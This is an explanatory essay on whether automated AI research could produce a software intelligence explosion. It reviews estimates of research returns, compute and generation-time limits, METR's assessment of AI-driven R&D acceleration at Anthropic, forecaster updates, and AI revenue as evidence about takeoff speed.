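To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and the number of researchers both double every year, r is 1. Eth and Davidson made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, and concluded that software efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range as 1 to 4 and lists other estimates, with central figures of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 and 1.3 for computer vision, and 1.9 for language models. The uncertainty is large, with one of the vision estimates ranging from 0.4 to 3.6. Of these four, only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1.

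Chan and colleagues used numbers like these to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. They averaged estimates from three areas of AI research to get an r of about 1.4, and started from a doubling time of four and a half months. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

In their calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, whereas the formula above would give 82%. The figures differ because the averaged data imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That seems too high, since people working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that doubling the workforce at most doubles the pace. If it exactly doubles the pace, the same r gives a tenfold speedup in about 23 months, which is slower but still worrying.

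All these calculations extrapolate from fields whose workforces grew by modest multiples to a workforce thousands of times larger. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in the standard models, a laboratory can divide research among any number of researchers, so every doubling of the workforce brings the same proportional speedup. This is implausible because some problems have to be solved in order. The essay still describes a technological explosion as probable, but argues that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

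### Chips for experiments

The historical estimates may also credit research with some progress that came from computing power, because the supply of chips grew along with the number of AI researchers. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones, so a field with no new chips might have gained much less from inventing it. A software intelligence explosion is by definition a period without new chips, so r may be lower during one than the historical record suggests. Chan and colleagues note, however, that most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of tools, which tends to make the estimates of r too low.

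Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If millions of automated researchers shared the chips that thousands of people use now, each would have very little computing power and would probably spend much of its time waiting for results.

How serious this is depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute experiments need and could continue to do so. But better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for the largest training runs. If a laboratory uses the freed compute to train a more capable model, and experiments must grow in proportion, then testing an idea takes the same share of its chips as before. The reply is much stronger if small experiments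 can predict results at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small training runs, and automated researchers might find better ways to do it. Chan and colleagues think more data is needed to settle this, and the laboratories hold most of it.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The largest training runs now last three months or more, and adding researchers does not make a run finish sooner. Ord's paper is about delays of this kind. It defines the generation time as the time it takes to get from an AI to the improved AI that it helps to build.

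The simple model has no generation time, so every tiny improvement makes the researchers more productive immediately. Ord compares the real process to the feedback from a microphone placed too close to a speaker. The howl grows in steps, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone each time, though it seems to swell continuously. If the microphone were 30 metres away, each step would last about a tenth of a second. In AI research, the steps could last months.

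This matters because A can become infinite by some date only if the laboratory goes round the loop infinitely many times before then. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Trips that take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, but the total for trips that take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, A stays finite at every date, however much each trip adds.

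Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but those gains soon run out unless someone also improves the model itself. With a minimum, progress would be faster than exponential while AI took over from people and the generation time fell, then exponential at a very high machine-driven rate, and would finally level off.

How much the takeoff slows depends on the minimum time for each trip round the loop. Suppose r = 1.2, the first doubling takes four months, and each trip doubles A. If a trip takes at least one month, the doubling time shortens as before for about 27 months and then stays at one month. By month 37, when efficiency becomes infinite in the simple model, the software is about two million times as efficient as at the start. If a trip takes at least three months, it is about two thousand times as efficient. Efficiency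 stays finite in both cases, as Ord argues, but only the three-month minimum makes the takeoff feel much slower.

Laboratories may be able to avoid long delays, because they can keep improving a model after its initial training instead of starting again, and more efficient training lets them reach a given level of ability with a shorter run. Eth and Davidson think such shortcuts could allow progress to keep accelerating. Laboratories might also make more progress in each generation. If every generation brings a bigger proportional gain than the last, growth is faster than exponential even if the generation time stays constant. Ord suggests that governments require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, which outsiders currently have to guess.

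### Research that AI cannot yet do

The simple model also assumes that AI can do every part of AI research, and that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates two kinds of progress:

- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
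- Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks.

An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the version of r for each must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. The laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks if only capability improves.

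For capability, Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have recently doubled about every 131 days, with slightly under half of the growth due to software. From the lengths of 96 tasks that people were timed on, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This puts the returns on capability at 3.45, well above 1, if the work of an AI laboratory resembles those tasks.

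Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli's central estimate is that it rises about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07.

Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

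Published figures for that rate differ greatly. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of four and a half months, which is more than a sixfold improvement every year. Their figure measures the efficiency of training models, whereas Tadepalli relies mainly on the efficiency of running them. Using their figure in his formula despite this difference would raise the returns on efficiency from 1.07 to about 2.1.

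The 49% estimate also omits some obstacles and includes explosions of very different speeds. Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs automated researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training could prevent an explosion in some of those draws. An explosion with returns barely above 1 would also be slow. With returns of 1.07, the simple formula makes each doubling 96% as long as the last. If the first doubling took nine months, roughly the current rate by Tadepalli's figures, the limit would be 17 years away. A huge automated workforce would shorten the first doubling and therefore the whole series, but the example shows that a software intelligence explosion can be too slow to count as a fast takeoff.

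### Coding, research judgement and the explosion

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides AI research into coding and judgement. Its AI Futures Model has three stages. The first extrapolates METR's time horizons until AI can replace a leading laboratory's entire coding staff. The forecasters have to guess how long a time horizon AI would need to do that.

Automated coding lets the laboratory set up experiments faster, but a fixed supply of chips limits how many it can run. In the second stage AI also acquires "taste", the model's term for the research judgement needed to choose directions, pick the most informative experiments and learn as much as possible from the results. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

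The third stage is the explosion, which comes mostly from improvements in AI's judgement. If that judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. Otherwise, progress slows until more chips arrive. Both outcomes occur in the model's simulations, and the fastest simulations reach superintelligence within months.

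Ord also thinks judgement matters more than coding. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says coding may not be what holds AI research back, since researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and notice the important conceptual problems. He thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and many of their values are educated guesses. One parameter describes whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder, and changing it can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR has published a simpler model with eight parameters, in which AI never does all of the research and people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, the staff can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f).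 That factor is 2 at 50% automation, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Progress depends on this labour and on computing power, which keeps growing.

METR's model does not treat research judgement separately, so it can't show whether an explosion would follow full automation. Software in the model improves more slowly than exponentially, but in most simulations AI still becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. If that is roughly right, the debate over whether r exceeds 1 matters less than it seems to for predicting how powerful AI will be in ten years. It matters more for predicting whether one laboratory could build AI that powerful with the chips it already has.

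### Letting the economy back in

A laboratory may be able to keep improving its software without the rest of the economy, but economic growth could still help. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two kinds of feedback. Advances in one field of research help the others, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

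In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, software research is fully automated and research in other sectors is only 5% automated. Output reaches the model's equivalent of infinity within six years. Tasks that resist automation don't change this conclusion, provided that AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

This is an argument for very fast growth, but not necessarily for a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense, because six years is long enough for output to double over four years before it doubles in one. The more the feedback depends on output funding research, the more likely the economy is to change visibly before the six years are over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise treats the software feedback loop as only one of three that could drive AI progress.

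### Learning without customers

In most of these models, A measures how efficiently AI works, so strictly speaking they describe an explosion of AI labour. Ord points out that even unlimited AI labour might do badly at some tasks. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and it may stall where no such check exists.

Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that AI cannot acquire general skill inside a data centre at all. On this view, AI gets good at what it practises. Coding is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, while for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can write convincingly about strategy in the game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Better learning algorithms wouldn't help much if the relevant data doesn't exist.

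Reed also doesn't think simulated practice can fill the gap, because an isolated laboratory cannot tell whether success in the simulation carries over to the world. Even in coding, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known test. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The problem is worse in business, since nobody knows what customers will choose until they choose it. AI companies would therefore have to deploy their models throughout the economy to get the data they need. If Reed is right, widespread use of weaker AI comes before superintelligence, as Christiano expected, but for a different reason.

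Physical experiments raise a similar difficulty. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. In the simulation, more intelligent agents choose better hypotheses but cannot make tests run faster. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. This result partly restates the assumption that intelligence cannot speed up tests, since a clever scientist might design a quicker one. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital fields, and AI research is mostly digital. Slow experiments are therefore a better reason to doubt that a superintelligence would transform medicine or manufacturing within weeks than to doubt that a laboratory could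 build one.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, used to hold a view close to Reed's. In December 2025 he expected a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI would learn by doing many different jobs. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

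AI's success in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. Critics had noted that AI was proving results without asking profound new questions. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where laboratories care more about whether a new training recipe works than about theory for its own sake. An automated researcher could make a lot of progress through persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields.

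Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in defining measures of progress that AI can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, for example, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that improvements in learning methods tend to help with other tasks too. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images.

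Patel still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can't do his video editing. But he expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would make AI generally capable. He cites a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

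This is a good answer for initial training, but Reed's argument is mainly about what comes afterwards. Reed says much of the recent progress has come from engineers who spend about a week at a time building a practice environment to correct one failure. AI could probably build these environments much faster. But for a job like running a company, it would also have to know what counts as doing well, and Patel's measures of general learning ability don't provide that. His forecast requires AI that learns so efficiently that it needs only a little experience of each job. A laboratory could look for such a learning method without customers, but it would have to test the method on some real jobs.

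## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Models of a software intelligence explosion start from a laboratory where AI does all the research. No laboratory has reached that point, but AI now does enough of the work to speed up progress. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let outsiders examine its internal records in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

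METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The published case for a speedup relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale to compare models released years apart. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

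The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

A lot also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, but a jump combined with a milder acceleration still fits quite well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph that way and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The distinction matters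 for forecasting because a one-off jump shouldn't be extrapolated.

METR guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

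Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI, so it is much easier for the public to check whether progress sped up than why it did. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it.

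### The same speedup, a year late?

OpenAI's models also began improving faster in 2024. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by about the same amount. If AI assistance had produced a second doubling on top of the first, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

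Epoch AI's earlier study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the part of this account about reasoning models. Researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration, best described by a separate trend for reasoning models that was two to three times as steep as the trend for other models.

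METR's position is compatible with some of this, since its 80% refers to what keeps progress fast now, not to what first sped it up. But OpenAI's progress stayed fast after 2024 without much help from AI, so a new training method can evidently sustain a faster trend for some time. METR may have good evidence that something else is happening at Anthropic. Without that evidence, it is much clearer that progress has accelerated than why.

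### From faster researchers to faster progress

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better software. Suppose each accounts for half of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Software would then have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

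Software progress in turn depends on experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, its pace is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling that pace with the same chips therefore takes nine times as much research labour. The same arithmetic can be applied across METR's range, on the assumption that AI labour causes the whole speedup:

| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labour |
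|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

If AI only doubled what each researcher got done, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. The table also shows that, under METR's estimate, AI could be multiplying what each researcher gets done by anything from less than 3 to 25.

Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. She starts from a range of four to nine but goes higher because faster research also uses up the easier ideas faster, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Tenfold means that a researcher gets ten days of working time for every calendar day. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

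### What employees say, and what they produce

Anthropic's staff informally report a benefit of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

AI tools have become much better since then, but their effect has become harder to measure. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who did take part probably benefited less from it, which would make the measured speedup too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to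 $50, which changed who volunteered. Nobody has a good way to time a programmer running several AI agents at once, either.

Surveys avoid these difficulties but have others. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

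It isn't always clear what employees mean when they estimate how much AI speeds up their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Read strictly, the claim means that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay judges such a gain very unlikely. An employee who finishes the coding in a quarter of the time may sincerely report "4x" even though the rest of the job takes as long as ever.

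Counting output can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Writing code is also the part of the job that AI does best, so engineers can produce much more of it and still wait just as long for experimental results.

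### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic has tried another approach, estimating who leads each piece of work. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so if Claude misjudged its own contribution, the estimate would be wrong too.

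The 26% is a share of work, so it is hard to compare with METR's figure. In METR's simple model of automation, AI that does 26% of the tasks multiplies effective labour by only 1.35, and a tenfold gain requires AI to do 90%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but most of a tenfold gain would have to come from that help. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably more informative than the level, provided the models applied the same standard throughout.

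Anthropic has a practical reason to measure how much AI speeds up its research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold that applies once progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much, if AI is plausibly the reason. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

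In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. No existing method can distinguish a 1.97-fold speedup from a twofold one, so when the threshold is exactly two, the conclusion depends heavily on the judgment of whoever writes the summary.

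### Work without clear answers

METR's twofold estimate applies to well-specified tasks. This matters because the abilities that are easiest to train are also the easiest to benchmark. Epoch AI found acceleration only in measures dominated by programming and mathematics. Its fourth measure, based on a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed none, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

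On 20 November, METR published new tests that covered more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated publicly available models, using some tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's original set. Performance on some kinds of task is still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its own researchers' job, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

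AI could double a laboratory's pace without being able to design a single useful evaluation. People at Anthropic still choose most of the questions, and AI can save them a great deal of time once they have chosen. Research could progress a long way like this, but it could not reach the Superhuman AI Researcher, which by definition works without human judgement. METR's tests are therefore some of the best evidence that full automation still requires something that today's public models lack. It is harder to say how much longer that will be true, because Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger than the ones METR tested, and a count of useful designs would stay at zero even if the designs were steadily improving.

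### What forecasters made of it

METR's report surprised many people who follow AI closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. (If the causes multiply, AI's 80% share of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) This put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below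 4%.

That forecast belonged to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now he and his co-authors all expect one in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
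| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but the methods aren't independent. They all rely on recent data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of it, and one takes employees' self-reports at face value. The earliest date also comes from discarding the simulations that disagree with METR. The forecasters' model had treated the present as very unlikely, so the remaining simulations are few and unusual. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, discarding simulations won't fix it. The forecasters are looking for what went wrong, and when they also required the speedup to have been 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later.

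In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the evidence strongly suggests that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He has changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, this labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better models.

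The link from better models to labour now looks much stronger to Davidson, because two years' worth of progress on the index brought far more useful labour than he would have guessed. A shortage of chips would show up in the link from labour to research effort. Progress at Anthropic doubled although training compute didn't grow any faster, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. There could still be a ceiling at several times today's pace, which Anthropic hasn't reached. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but "far from inevitable".

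Other forecasters still disagree widely. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2025 that full automation was probably decades away. He now gives about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance of a very similar milestone before 2028. Christiano thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Superintelligence that soon would almost certainly arrive before weaker AI had transformed the economy. Christiano used to put the chance of a fast takeoff at any date at about 30%, and he now sees roughly the same chance of one within the next year.

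## What AI revenue before AGI says about takeoff speed

A four-year doubling of world output is a poor early warning because nobody can confirm it until the four years are nearly over. In 2023 Christiano suggested watching the yearly revenue of general AI systems, which moves sooner. By general AI systems he meant very large deep learning models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. He argued that most people in AI safety eventually expect explosive growth, meaning AI powerful enough to double world output every year, but disagree about how large AI's economic impact will be before then.

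On the slow view, AI revenue climbs to tens of trillions of dollars a year before the economy is fully automated, so full automation will look like a natural extension of the trend. On the fast view, revenue is smaller when the explosion begins, but Christiano didn't know how much smaller. He guessed somewhere between $10 million, if something like "ten people in a basement" built the AI, and $10 trillion, just short of the slow view's figure.

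### Working out the update

If all six of those powers of ten are equally likely under the fast view, the explosion is as likely to begin when revenue is between $10 million and $100 million as when it is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

Suppose AI revenue passes $100 billion without an intelligence explosion. This was certain on the slow view but had a one-in-three chance on the fast view, because two of the range's six powers of ten lie above $100 billion. The observation is three times as likely on the slow view, so it triples the odds in favor of that view. The last column below shows the result for someone who began with even odds.

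| Yearly revenue | Share of the fast view's range used up | Shift in the odds towards slow | Chance of fast takeoff, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 40% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 33% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 25% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 14% |
| $10 trillion | all | no limit | 0% |

Christiano expected revenue of about $1 billion in 2023 and correctly wrote that a third of the range had been passed. Later tenfold increases shift the odds more. Going from $10 million to $100 million changes them by a factor of only 1.2, while going from $100 billion to $1 trillion doubles them.

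Until the explosion happens, this test can only favour slow takeoff. Christiano admitted this and thought it unavoidable. If Alice expects the world to end on a fixed date and Bob expects it to end at some random moment before then, each day the world survives is slight evidence against Bob's view.

### Does the fast view predict anything about revenue?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected that Christiano was attributing claims to him that he had not made. Byrnes regarded language models as useful software rather than early versions of AGI, and he saw no connection between what such software earns and the speed of takeoff once somebody works out how to build AGI. He compared his position to the law of conservation of energy, which is not enough to calculate the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. He thought it would be silly to conclude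 that the law "predicts" a half-life spread evenly between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe.

Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about what comes before AGI. If weaker systems transform the world, the takeoff is slow, whatever AGI does later. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore think that weaker systems will stay below some level of impact, and enough revenue from those systems would be evidence against that belief. Byrnes could place the limit somewhere between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case revenue of $100 billion would not change his view. But Christiano asked what principle makes $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

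Byrnes suggested that AI without AGI might become about as important as the internet and then level off. He also thought the first steps of the test were too easy. Translation was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s, so it would have been unreasonable to expect AI revenue to stay below $1 billion. He argued that a theory shouldn't get much credit for an obvious prediction when it also makes an astonishing one. Christiano didn't think the first prediction had been obvious. He hadn't known beforehand whether a model trained to imitate people could handle customer support or write useful code. Successes like these had raised his probability that scaled-up deep learning would transform the world soon from 25% to 50%.

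The arithmetic can accommodate both of them. The generative AI industry now earns nearly $200 billion a year, and what that figure implies depends heavily on the range someone starts with:

| Where the fast view puts the explosion | Share used up at $200 billion | Shift in the odds towards slow |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 72% | 3.5 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 61% | 2.6 |
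| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 58% | 2.4 |
| $100 billion to $10 trillion | 15% | 1.2 |

(Christiano accepted $100 trillion as a more generous upper end, since AI would have to earn about that much to meet his usual definition.)

Revenue is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a small, obscure project will build AGI, but weak evidence against the view of people who always expected a big industry first and an explosion soon afterwards. Byrnes has a good case that most sensible versions of the fast view in 2023 should have had takeoff starting from revenue well above $10 million. Christiano is right that they can't have it starting from no revenue at all.

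### Revenue up to the summer of 2026

Christiano thought AI revenue was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years, possibly sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that level in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracked the two companies' combined run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Period | Run rate at the start | Run rate at the end | Growth, as a yearly rate |
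|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave almost the same growth figures in the spring: 3.2-fold for 2024, 4.7-fold for 2025 and an annualised 8-fold for the first months of 2026. His totals exclude Gemini because Google's AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

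Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- or fourfold. As Anthropic's share of total revenue rose, the total would have grown faster even if neither company's growth rate had changed. But Anthropic's growth also sped up. It more than tripled its run rate in the first quarter of 2026, which would mean at least 81-fold growth if it continued for a year. Todd doubted it could, because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also guessed that tenfold growth would start to level off during 2026, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

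The research firm Exponential View estimated that revenue for the whole generative AI industry was approaching $200 billion a year in August. Citing this estimate, You and Bye call it about a thousandth of the world economy. It is closer to a five-hundredth if world output is $100 trillion, the round figure Davidson uses, but the difference hardly matters on a scale of powers of ten.

### The autumn slowdown

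Anthropic's filing to go public contains the most reliable figures. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%.

That is a sharp slowdown, but growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to about 4.7-fold a year, the same pace as the two companies' combined growth in 2025. OpenAI grew by about 50% over the same quarter, so Anthropic had stopped outgrowing it. This answers a question Todd raised in the spring, though OpenAI's growth was unusually fast at the time.

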